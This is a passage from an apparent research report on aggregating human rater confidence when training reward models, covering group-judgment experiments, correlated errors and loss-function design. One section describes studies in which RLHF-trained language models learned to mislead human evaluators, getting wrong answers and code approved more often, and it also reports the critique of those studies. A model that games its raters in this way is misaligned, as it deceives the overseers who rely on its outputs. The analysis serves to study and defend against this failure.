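| Individual students | 46.99 |
| Confidence-weighted Borda count | 41.12 |
| Plain Borda count | 39.96 |
| Group discussion | 36.88 |

All three group methods did better than the individual students, but the differences among the three methods were not statistically significant, so confidence weighting had no clear effect.

One reason is that the students' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. In the best-fitting statistical model, each extra point of confidence was associated with an error only 0.11 places smaller, which could easily have been due to chance. Moving from the lowest confidence to the highest would have reduced the error by less than half a place, compared with an average error of about three places per item. The relationship also differed between items.

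The weights, however, rose steeply with confidence, as if it were very informative. Each extra point of confidence multiplied a student's weight by 2.7, so a confidence of 5 counted 55 times as much as a 1. Three students who reported 1, 3 and 5 would get 2%, 12% and 87% of the total weight. If their errors were independent and equally large, their combined ranking would be about as noisy as an average of 1.3 students instead of three. The formula was not based on how often students were right at each confidence level, so the experiment tested uncalibrated weights.

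Hamada and colleagues put more emphasis on the small size of the groups. They drew simulated groups of up to 50 from the same students and varied how strongly confidence affected the weights. In large groups, moderate weighting did better than counting all votes equally, probably because many votes still affect the result even when the weights are very unequal, so the slight advantage of the more confident students can improve the decision. But developers usually have only a handful of raters per pair, and weighting showed no benefit in groups that small.

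### Medical diagnosis and lie detection

The medical evidence is better for pooling judgments than for weighting them by confidence. Bang and Frith describe studies of skin and breast cancer in which the majority verdict of independent doctors was more accurate than the best individual doctor's. Every vote counted equally, so these studies do not show whether weighting votes by stated confidence would have improved accuracy further.

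Meyen and colleagues mention another medical study, by Hautz and others, in which pairs of medical students made more accurate diagnoses than the confidence-weighted rule predicted. With two people, the rule can only choose the more confident student's diagnosis, whereas a real pair can reconsider the case together.

Meyen and colleagues also discuss a lie-detection experiment by Klein and Epley, in which people's confidence was poorly calibrated, but real groups still did better than a simple majority of their members' private votes. The participants had marked their confidence on a nine-point verbal scale, and Meyen and colleagues suggest that participants may have conveyed it more accurately in conversation than on the scale.

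### Discussing before averaging

A group can produce an answer that no weighting of its members' votes would give. Meyen and colleagues illustrate this with three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not.

Suppose three people know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect, and each also knows a different fact that suggests innocence. If the odds of guilt start at even and each fact doubles or halves them, each person thinks the suspect is 67% likely to be guilty. Adding their log-odds gives 89%, because the rule counts the two incriminating facts three times. If they share all five facts, the probability of guilt falls to 33%. The researchers suggest weighting separate pieces of evidence instead of people, though a developer would then have to ask raters for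 their reasons as well as their confidence.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) studied group discussion with an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Each person had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone could revise their own answers to all eight. The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data (1,400 people).

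The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. On questions the groups had not discussed, second answers reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second try alone does not explain the improvement. A follow-up with 100 students in 20 groups gave a similar result.

Discussion made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups' answers. It also made the group answers less biased than the average of their members' initial answers. These effects explain why one group's answer was no better than the average of five separate answers, while four groups did much better than 20 separate people.

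In an invented example, the average of five separate answers is 10 metres too high and varies by 4 metres from one set of people to the next. Group answers are 5 metres too high and vary by 9 metres. The typical error is nearly the same, at 10.8 metres for the separate answers and 10.3 for the group answers. Averaging the results from four sets of people halves the variation but leaves the bias, so the typical error falls to 10.2 metres for the separate answers and 6.7 for the group answers.

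Once people have talked, their answers are no longer independent, so a developer should not count them as separate votes. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower than when they averaged the same number of revised answers from people in the same group. The average of five revised answers from five different groups was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's initial answers. Getting those five answers required 25 people to take part in discussions.

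The researchers also checked whether groups were just favouring their most confident members. They calculated the answer each group would have given if it had averaged its members' answers in proportion to their initial confidence, followed its most confident member, or used one of five other rules. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules. In the follow-up, students said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions. But the researchers used the raw 0-to-10 confidence ratings as weights without checking how they related to accuracy, so better weights might have narrowed the gap between the weighted average and the groups' real answers.

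Discussion does not always help. Hamada and colleagues found that it had no significant advantage over a plain Borda count. They also cite a study by Lee and Shi in which three people who estimated the prices of household items separately were more accurate on average than groups of three who agreed on a price.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used groups of three or four human raters to judge debates, keeping the groups small because AI oversight has to be efficient. In ordinary preference data, the three to five raters per pair are enough for only one group discussion, and a single discussion gave no advantage in the Buenos Aires experiment. Using several small groups would be easier to justify for gold questions, because each answer affects the weights on many later judgements.

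### How closely these tasks resemble rating AI outputs

Confidence weighting worked best when people's mistakes were independent, as in the coin experiment. Raters comparing two chatbot responses all read the same text, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. But the partners in Bahrami's first experiment also saw identical displays, and their mistakes came mainly from noise in each partner's own vision. Pooling should similarly reduce mistakes that raters make through haste or inattention, but not mistakes they share.

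The survival task shows that confidence also has to predict accuracy. People tend to feel unsure when a visual signal is hard to see, but someone who doesn't know that matches need oxygen may feel sure that matches would be useful on the moon. Many ratings of AI outputs also depend on what the rater knows. A rater checking simple arithmetic can probably tell when she has lost track, but a rater reading legal advice may not know about an exception that the response left out. Developers should therefore check how well confidence predicts accuracy for each kind of request, and weight raters equally where it doesn't.

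Human raters are likely to differ more in ability than the members of most of these pairs did. On a specialist request, an expert could be right 90% of the time and a layperson 60%, a gap too wide for sharing confidence to help a pair. Unlike the pairs, the developer can use gold questions in each subject to learn whose confidence to discount.

All of these tasks also had an answer the researchers could check. The survival task came closest to preference data, because its answer was an expert ranking rather than a physical fact. None of the tasks reproduced the situation that concerns AISI, in which the system being rated knows more than its raters. In the coin experiment, group members agreed on a wrong answer with high confidence too rarely for Meyen and colleagues to tell how well the weighted vote matches real groups in such cases.

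## When confident raters share a mistake

A misleading sentence in a response can lead several raters to make the same mistake. Extra raters then add less information than they would if their mistakes were independent, and their high confidence makes the shared mistake harder to notice.

### How many independent raters a group is worth

Suppose n raters score a response, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of their average score is

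V = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Independent raters (r = 0) would have a variance of σ²/n. Comparing the two formulas gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would do as well as the correlated group:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent raters.

| Raters hired | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
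|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent raters never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between raters. At r = 0.3, hiring a hundred raters instead of ten adds the equivalent of less than one independent rater.

The formula uses the correlation between raters' errors, not their verdicts, because two excellent raters agree on nearly everything by both being right, and that agreement does no harm. A developer can estimate the correlation from gold questions. If two raters are each wrong on 30% of these questions, both will be wrong on 9% of them if their errors are independent, and on about 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI raters, counting how often three language models repeat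 another AI judge's wrong answers and comparing that with the number expected if the errors were independent.

The log-odds rule doesn't correct for shared errors. If ten raters are each 70% sure that an answer is right, multiplying their odds gives about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. If the noise in their evidence is normally distributed and correlates at 0.3, the correct total is the summed log-odds divided by the same 1 + (n − 1)r. This lowers the total from 8.47 to 2.29 and the probability to 91%. A developer who used the uncorrected total as a soft label would train the reward model towards a reward gap of 8.5 when the evidence supports 2.3.

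Dividing the total leaves the verdict unchanged, but only because every pair of raters has the same correlation. Suppose three raters are each 70% sure that a piece of code works because they all trusted the same comment in the code, while a fourth ran it and is 80% sure that it fails. The log-odds rule puts the probability that the code works at 76%. Counting the three as one rater lowers that probability to 37%.

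An average correlation can also hide a small set of pairs on which nearly everyone is wrong. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A majority of five such raters is right 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 80%, because the larger group gets almost every misleading pair wrong. If the raters' errors were independent across all the pairs, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time and a majority of 101 almost always.

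### When confidence follows the consensus

Confidence weighting would help with misleading pairs if the few raters who got them right were surer than the many who got them wrong, but Koriat found the opposite. In his first study, though, choosing the surer person's answer improved accuracy overall. Working alone, 38 people did the odd-patch task from Bahrami's experiments and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat adjusted the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, then paired people on paper and took the surer partner's answer for each display. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner, and were more accurate than the better partner's in 18 of 19 pairs. Taking the surest of three people's answers raised accuracy to 71.9%.

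Most people were right on most of those displays. Koriat next reanalysed two experiments designed to include items that mislead most people. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the lines and the shapes.

| Items | Better partner | Surer partner on each item | Less sure partner on each item |
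|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

When most people were wrong, taking the surer partner's answer each time was less accurate than always taking the same partner's answer, whichever partner that was. Taking the less sure partner's answer was the most accurate. Koriat found the same reversal with general-knowledge questions, and again in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015). In his example, if two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Copenhagen or Oslo, the surer one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is probably wrong.

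Koriat's explanation is that people answer by calling to mind a few considerations from a pool that everyone shares, and feel confident when those considerations point the same way. In an invented example, 70% of the considerations in the pool favour the wrong answer, and each person thinks of three. About 78% of people choose the wrong answer, and for 44% of them all three considerations agree. The other 22% choose the right answer, and all three agree for only 13% of them. Confidence here reflects how strongly the shared pool favours one answer, so it is a good guide to the truth only when the pool favours the right answer.

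A developer who can't tell which pairs are misleading has to apply the same rule to every pair. In the line and shape experiments, following the more confident partner scored 3.4 points higher than the better partner on ordinary items and 6.7 points lower on misleading ones. On those figures, the rule improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of the items are misleading. In the British Psychological Society's account of the study, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asks whether any cues reveal in advance which kind of question a group is facing. Without such cues, the developer has to estimate the share of misleading pairs from gold questions, and easy gold questions will make the estimate too low.

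Koriat also asked the same people to judge the items twice, a week apart. A person's two decisions correlated at 0.63, while the decisions of two different people correlated at 0.02. By the formula above, two judgements from one person are worth 1.2 independent ones, and two judgements from different people are worth almost two. On items that most people got right, the surer answer was 2.7 points more accurate than the less sure one when both came from one person, and 6.6 points when they came from two people. Paying one rater to judge a pair twice is therefore much less useful than paying a second rater.

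### Asking raters to predict the other votes

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the correct answer when only a minority gives it. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

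Prelec and colleagues' main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, so most say yes. When the researchers asked 33 people at MIT, those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident, so weighting by confidence did not correct the majority's mistake. But people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and thought that others did not.

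The paper compares this question with "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?", where the correct answer is yes. It models the people answering each question as ideal reasoners who start with the same background knowledge and then each receive one private piece of evidence.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
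| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

For Philadelphia, the group predicts that 81% will vote yes, but only 67% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted. For Columbia, the group predicts 42% and 67% vote yes, so "yes" is more popular than predicted. In both cases, the surprisingly popular answer is correct.

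The votes and confidence reports are identical for the two questions, but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational raters. A majority vote gives yes for both, and adding raw log-odds gives no for both. The questions differ in the shared background knowledge, which favours Philadelphia by 7 to 5 and counts against Columbia by 2 to 1. A developer who knew those starting odds could get both answers right by subtracting them from each report, as in the base-rate correction described earlier. When the developer doesn't know the starting odds, the predictions supply similar information.

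Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. Together these two figures imply that weighting by stated confidence made about 15% fewer errors than a plain majority vote. (The paper counts 290 such questions, but the three studies it lists as measuring confidence contain only 210.)

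Shared knowledge distorted the vote on art prices. People know that expensive artworks are rare, so they guess low when unsure. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time, because it counted the same background knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a piece high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

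The design of the tests probably made the gains larger than a developer would see. Every state-capital question named the state's most populous city, which people may mistake for the capital, as with Philadelphia. On those questions, the method made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. The researchers also chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. On these, the method made only 14% fewer errors, partly because people usually predicted that answers would split almost evenly, which gave the method little information.

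The theory also assumes an unlimited number of people, while the studies used between 12 and 51 per question. But in the model, even five ideal raters would be enough for the surprisingly popular answer to be correct 87% of the time for Philadelphia and 95% for Columbia, compared with 21% and 79% for a majority vote. Real predictions are noisier, and the noise may not average out across five raters.

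A developer could add the method to a rating form with one extra question, such as "What share of other raters will prefer A?", and would need no gold answers. A rater who spotted a hidden flaw in A would choose B and predict that most people would miss the flaw. Dishonest predictions could distort the result, but Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters for accurate predictions. The method cannot supply information that the raters lack. If nobody notices the flaw, everyone chooses A, A gets slightly more votes than the group predicted, and the method wrongly picks A.

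### Raters who see each other's answers

Raters can also pick up a shared mistake from one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing asked 144 people to estimate answers to factual questions five times in a row. Between rounds, some saw the other participants' estimates or their average, and others saw neither. Those who saw this information gave increasingly similar answers, but the group's collective error did not shrink. They also became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy.

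That increase in confidence is especially harmful under the log-odds rule. If five raters judge alone and each is 65% sure of the same answer, the rule gives a probability of 96%. If they then see that they agree and each raises her report to 80%, the rule gives 99.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the answer. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by Minson and Mueller showing that people who make judgements together are more confident and, as a result, take less input from others.

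Later researchers disputed how general the harm is. Farrell replied in the same year that individual estimates in the experiment moved closer to the truth, even though the crowd as a whole gained nothing. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in 2017 that exchanging estimates made group averages more accurate when nobody was central in the network, but that a dominant central person could make them less accurate. The groups in Buenos Aires, who exchanged arguments as well as numbers, also beat the average of separate answers. Bang and Frith argue that discussion succeeds because people test the reasons behind an opinion, and a good argument tends to sway them more than a confident tone.

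These findings are compatible if the effect of sharing depends on what people share. A rater who sees only a number or a vote count has a reason to agree but no way to check whether the others are right, while an argument can reveal a fact she had missed. A developer who wants both independent judgments and the benefits of discussion can collect separate ratings first and let raters exchange reasons afterwards.

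### Mistakes that training encourages

Koriat's misleading items were the same for everyone and did not change during the study. But in RLHF, the system being trained writes the responses, so if some wrong answers win approval because they are fluent and well organised, training makes such answers more common. The errors that remain after training are then disproportionately ones that raters miss, and different raters miss the same ones.

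Equal weighting can already reward a wrong answer that fools raters, because an undeserved approval counts as much as a deserved one. Confidence weighting adds another way for a wrong answer to earn a high reward. Suppose more polished wording fools no additional raters but raises the confidence of those already fooled from 75% to 95%. The reward stays the same with equal weights, but with log-odds weights each mistaken vote counts 2.94 instead of 1.10.

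Confident mistakes can have a large effect on a reward model. Suppose raters compare a correct response with a persuasive wrong one and split evenly. Those who prefer the wrong response are 95% sure, and those who noticed the error are 70% sure. With equal weights, the reward model learns to score the two responses equally. If each choice is weighted in the loss in proportion to its log-odds, the choices for the wrong response carry 78% of the total weight, and the model learns to score that response about 1.2 higher. If the two confidence levels were swapped, the model would favour the correct response by the same amount.

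Weighting raters by confidence could help early in training and do harm later. While persuasive errors are rare, the more confident raters are mostly right, so weighting improves the labels. Once such errors make up a large share of the pairs on which raters disagree, weighting favours the wrong response. A developer who tested the weights only at the start would miss this change.

### An experiment on misled raters

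Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after training. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which choice was right. In the programming task, it wrote a program, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it worked. To train the model, the researchers used two reward models for the reading task. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, after noticing that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

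| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, raters went from slightly better than guessing to worse, so the right log-odds weight for an average vote fell from 0.29 to −0.34. A developer who had measured rater reliability on the untrained model's outputs would still have been using 0.29.

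Wen and colleagues also recorded raters' confidence on a five-point scale, and they call these results preliminary. After the model was trained, readers marked more of the wrong arguments as correct with 100% confidence. Programmers marked more of the wrong programs as correct mainly with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. One rater was 100% sure that a wrong program worked after it passed all four tests she wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset. Her confidence was reasonable given the evidence she had, and another rater who tried similar simple tests would probably have reached the same conclusion.

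The researchers warn against treating the confidence labels as probabilities, and the way they paid raters shows why. Programmers earned $9 for a correct judgement at 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $4 and $2 at 75%. A rater who is guessing expects $5 by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75%, so a programmer who wanted to earn the most would always have claimed certainty. Pay for the reading task did not depend on confidence, which makes the readers' confidence reports easier to interpret but gave them no financial reason to be careful.

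Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute whether the training was realistic. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), they found that the code cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could not learn to be right, and the reward models, which did not see the passages, could only judge how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings, and they tested neither the other reward model nor the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

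A version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say such truncation is common in popular training software, though leading laboratories may be able to avoid it. They also say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but real people, given the passage and some time, still approved most of the wrong arguments and were often certain about them. The disputed set-up also resembles the situation that concerns AISI, in which whoever supplies the reward cannot check the answer. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen in that situation, not how often it arises. Wen and colleagues did not weight judgements by confidence, so their study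 doesn't measure how much worse weighting would have made the outcome.

### Newer evidence on confidence in persuasive errors

More recent studies measure how persuasive text affects confidence, although none of them trained a model on the results. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The questions were hard. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% right and reported 64% confidence on average. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

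In the first experiment, people whose assistant had been right four times in a row discussed a question they had been unsure about. When the assistant argued for the false answer, their confidence moved towards it by 46 points on the paper's measure. The comparison included only 24 people, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Across the experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only for people who were already very confident in their own answer. Knowing the subject beforehand seems to offer some protection, but there is little protection for raters who start out unsure and whose final confidence comes mostly from the text in front of them.

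An assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time when they never learned the right answers, and 21% of the time when they learned them after each conversation. These participants were taking advice, not rating training data, but the result suggests that it would help to show raters the answers to gold questions promptly. That could correct their confidence before they judge the next response, whereas a recalibration curve only adjusts it after they have judged.

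*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that dense answers with many references can mislead raters together. Over three rounds of evaluation, its evaluators tended to treat such answers as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also gave different explanations when their scores were unanimous. A developer who asked for reasons might mistake these explanations for separate evidence, even if the long reference list had swayed every rater.

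Raters are sometimes less confident when they are wrong. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave relatively high marks for logic to arguments that generalised hastily from a few cases, but were less confident in those marks. The paper suggests that they may have sensed a problem they couldn't identify. Weighting by confidence would have reduced the influence of those mistakes.

### Whether raters can signal that they cannot judge

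That last result supports the main argument for confidence weighting here. A rater who has no idea whether a proof is valid can report 50% instead of voting based on its style, so a persuasive style has less influence on the reward model.

The argument depends on raters noticing when they are out of their depth, but a further experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that their doubt instead reflects how weak an explanation sounds. When the researchers trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct, answers on the reading task became more accurate but the explanations did not become more convincing, and raters often chose "unsure". These raters had the same passage and the same three minutes as those who confidently approved wrong arguments, so their doubt does not seem to have come from being less able to check. If a developer had given "unsure" judgements no weight, many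 correct but poorly explained answers would have dropped out of the training data, while persuasive wrong ones would have stayed in.

Results were better on the programming task. When the researchers trained models on correctness, raters became both more confident and better calibrated. Raters could run the programs, so their confidence depended partly on evidence that the model's wording did not affect. The benefit was limited to models trained on all the tests, because models trained on only the two simplest tests had produced programs that passed the raters' own tests and still failed.

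A rating form could ask raters whether they checked an answer, separately from how confident they are. A rater who finds a legal argument convincing but has not looked up the cases it cites could say so, and the developer could limit the weight of her vote however sure she feels. Gold questions taken from the current model's outputs would show whether such votes should get any weight at that stage of training. These questions should include wrong answers that earlier raters approved.

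Even a rater who always recognises when she can't judge a response can only withdraw a bad label, not replace it with a good one. If no rater can judge most of the responses to a difficult request, and they honestly say so, the developer has little to train on. The reward model then has to extrapolate from easier requests where raters could tell right from wrong.

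## Putting confidence into the training loss

A rater's confidence affects a reward model only if it changes the training loss. A developer can drop unsure judgements, multiply each judgement's loss by a weight, replace the label with a probability, or require a larger reward gap on some pairs. These four methods can produce different reward models from the same confidence reports.

### Four changes to the loss

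Let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The ordinary loss is −log sigmoid(d), and each training step pushes d up in proportion to the steepness of the loss, 1 − sigmoid(d). In DPO, d is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and the same four changes apply.

The table shows how each method treats a judgement that a rater is 90% sure of. The sample weight is her log-odds weight of 2.20, and the margin is 1.

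| Method | Loss | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 3 | Loss is lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop judgements below a threshold | −log sigmoid(d) if she is sure enough, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | No finite d |
| Sample weight w | −w log sigmoid(d) | 1.10 | 0.10 | No finite d |
| Soft label q | −[q log sigmoid(d) + (1 − q) log sigmoid(−d)] | 0.40 | −0.05 | d = log(q/(1 − q)) = 2.20 |
| Margin m | −log sigmoid(d − m) | 0.73 | 0.12 | No finite d |

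Only the soft label sets a finite target for the reward gap, d. Its push on the gap is q − sigmoid(d), which reaches zero when the model's predicted probability equals q. If the gap grows beyond that point, the push turns negative and narrows it. The loss can also be written as −log sigmoid(d) + (1 − q)d, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap, with a higher rate when the rater is less sure.

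The loss on a soft label is lowest when the gap equals the rater's log-odds weight, which is 0.41 for a judgement at 60% confidence and 2.20 for one at 90%. Soft labels also work partly as weights, because at d = 0 the gradient from the 90% judgement is four times as large as the gradient from the 60% one.

A sample weight scales the loss on a judgement without changing which score gaps give a lower loss. If a judgement that is 60% reliable gets a weight of 0.41, its loss is still lower at a gap of 3 than at a gap of 2, and lower still at a gap of 10. Dropping judgements is equivalent to giving every judgement a weight of either 0 or 1. A margin of m shifts the whole loss curve to the right, so the loss at a gap of m equals what it would have been at a tie without the margin.

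The number q can also come from sources other than a rater's own report. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reward models that use collected preference probabilities as soft labels. In *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025), Cao, Xu and colleagues estimate from the data how likely each label is to be correct and use that probability in the same formula.

### Where a sample weight makes a difference

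A sample weight affects the final result only where judgements compete, meaning that the model can't fit one better without fitting another worse. Judgements compete directly when two raters choose opposite responses in the same pair. Judgements on different pairs compete if the model can't distinguish between the pairs.

Suppose a reward model's only input is which of two responses is longer. In 60 pairs, raters prefer the longer response and are 60% sure. In 40 other pairs, they prefer the shorter one and are 90% sure. With equal weights, the model assigns the longer response a 0.60 probability of being better. With log-odds weights, the 40 more confident judgements make up 78% of the total weight, so the model assigns the shorter response a 0.78 probability of being better.

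The reversal is right, but 0.78 is too high. If the raters are calibrated, the shorter response is better in 36 of the 40 pairs and 24 of the 60, or 60% overall. Soft labels give 0.60. Log-odds weights are correct for combining votes on one question, but here each pair is a separate question, so the model should learn an average.

If a model can fit all the raters' judgements at once, weighting them only changes how fast it learns from each. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested this on neural network classifiers, with weights as unequal as 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data the results were usually indistinguishable from unweighted training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows mathematically that weights change the solution a linear model approaches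 only when the model can't fit all the examples.

The 2018 study also found that weights regained some influence under L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops a model from widening its gaps indefinitely. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed this with image classifiers. It found no such effect with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

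These networks were classifiers, and developers usually stop training reward models much sooner. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models, describes training the reward models for one pass over the data because longer training made them overfit. Weights probably matter after one pass, but their effect depends on the length of training and the strength of the regularisation as well as on the raters' confidence, so a weight of 2 won't always have the same effect. A soft label of 0.8 sets the same target gap however long the training lasts.

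### Pooling before training

The three-rater example shows how much the method can matter. Suppose A is 90% sure that the first of two responses is better, while B and C are each 60% sure that the second is. The table shows the probability a reward model would learn for the first response if it could fit this pair freely.

| What the developer does | Probability that the first response is better | Reward gap |
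|---|---|---|
| Adds the log-odds, then trains on one soft label | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Weights each label's loss by its log-odds | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Trains on each report as a separate soft label | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Weights each label's loss by raw confidence | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Weights all three labels equally | 0.33 | −0.69 |

With log-odds weights in the loss, A's label pushes the gap up with weight 2.20, and the other two labels push it down with a combined weight of 0.81. The two sides balance when the predicted probability equals A's share of the total weight, 2.20/3.01 = 0.73. Pooling instead subtracts 0.81 from 2.20, which gives log-odds of 1.39, or the same probability of 0.80 as before.

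Raw confidence is a poor weight because it gives a 50% guess more than half the influence of a 90% judgement. B and C together then outweigh A, and the model learns the wrong order. Subtracting 50% from each report first would give weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a probability of 0.67 for A's choice. Dropping every judgement below 70% would leave only A's label, and training would keep pushing the model's probability above 90%.

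The two methods can differ by much more than the gap between 0.73 and 0.80. Suppose two raters disagree, one 99% sure and the other 90% sure. Pooling gives the surer rater's choice a probability of 92%, while weighting the losses gives it 68%. If the raters are 60% and 55% sure, pooling gives 55% and weighting the losses gives 67%. The result of weighting the losses depends only on the ratio of the weights, which is about two to one in both cases, so it is nearly the same for two confident raters as for two who are almost guessing.

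Unanimous votes show the same problem. If three raters are each 60% sure that the same response is better, pooling their votes gives a probability of 77%. But because no votes favor the other response, a weighted loss keeps widening the gap between the two scores, as it would if all three raters were certain.

The order of the steps therefore determines whether the developer adds up the raters' evidence or averages it, and the right choice again depends on whether that evidence is separate. A developer who pools also has to keep the resulting probability as a soft label, because training on the winning response with a weight of 1.39 would bring back a loss that keeps pushing the model toward that response without limit.

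Many preference datasets have only one rater per pair, so ratings can't be pooled within a pair. The reward model can only average ratings across pairs that it represents similarly.

### Margins from preference strength

The best-known change to the loss uses preference strength instead of confidence. Meta's raters chose the better response and then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". For the Llama 2 reward models, Meta turned these answers into margins in the loss and tested two margin sizes on its helpfulness data.

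| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin m | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margin m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy with no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

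The small margin raised overall accuracy by half a percentage point. Most of the gain came from pairs with a clear difference, where the model was already most accurate. The large margin helped slightly more on those pairs but lowered accuracy on the closest ones.

Margins also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, more strongly when the margin was large. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and suggested more work on calibrating rewards. The shift follows from the formula, since a margin encourages wider gaps between scores without limiting them.

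A rater may choose the lowest point on Meta's scale either because the responses are almost equally good or because she can't tell which is better. In the earlier examples, a trivial spelling mistake and a medical dose that the rater couldn't check would get the same label. A margin of 0 suits the spelling mistake, but the responses that differ on the dose may differ greatly in quality, and the dataset has no record of that.

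Lambert writes that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished with scale, and that no standard way of using preference strength has emerged. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's raters still chose among four levels of preference strength, but Meta used them as a threshold, merging the top two levels and discarding pairs in the bottom two.

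### Scaling the loss by preference strength

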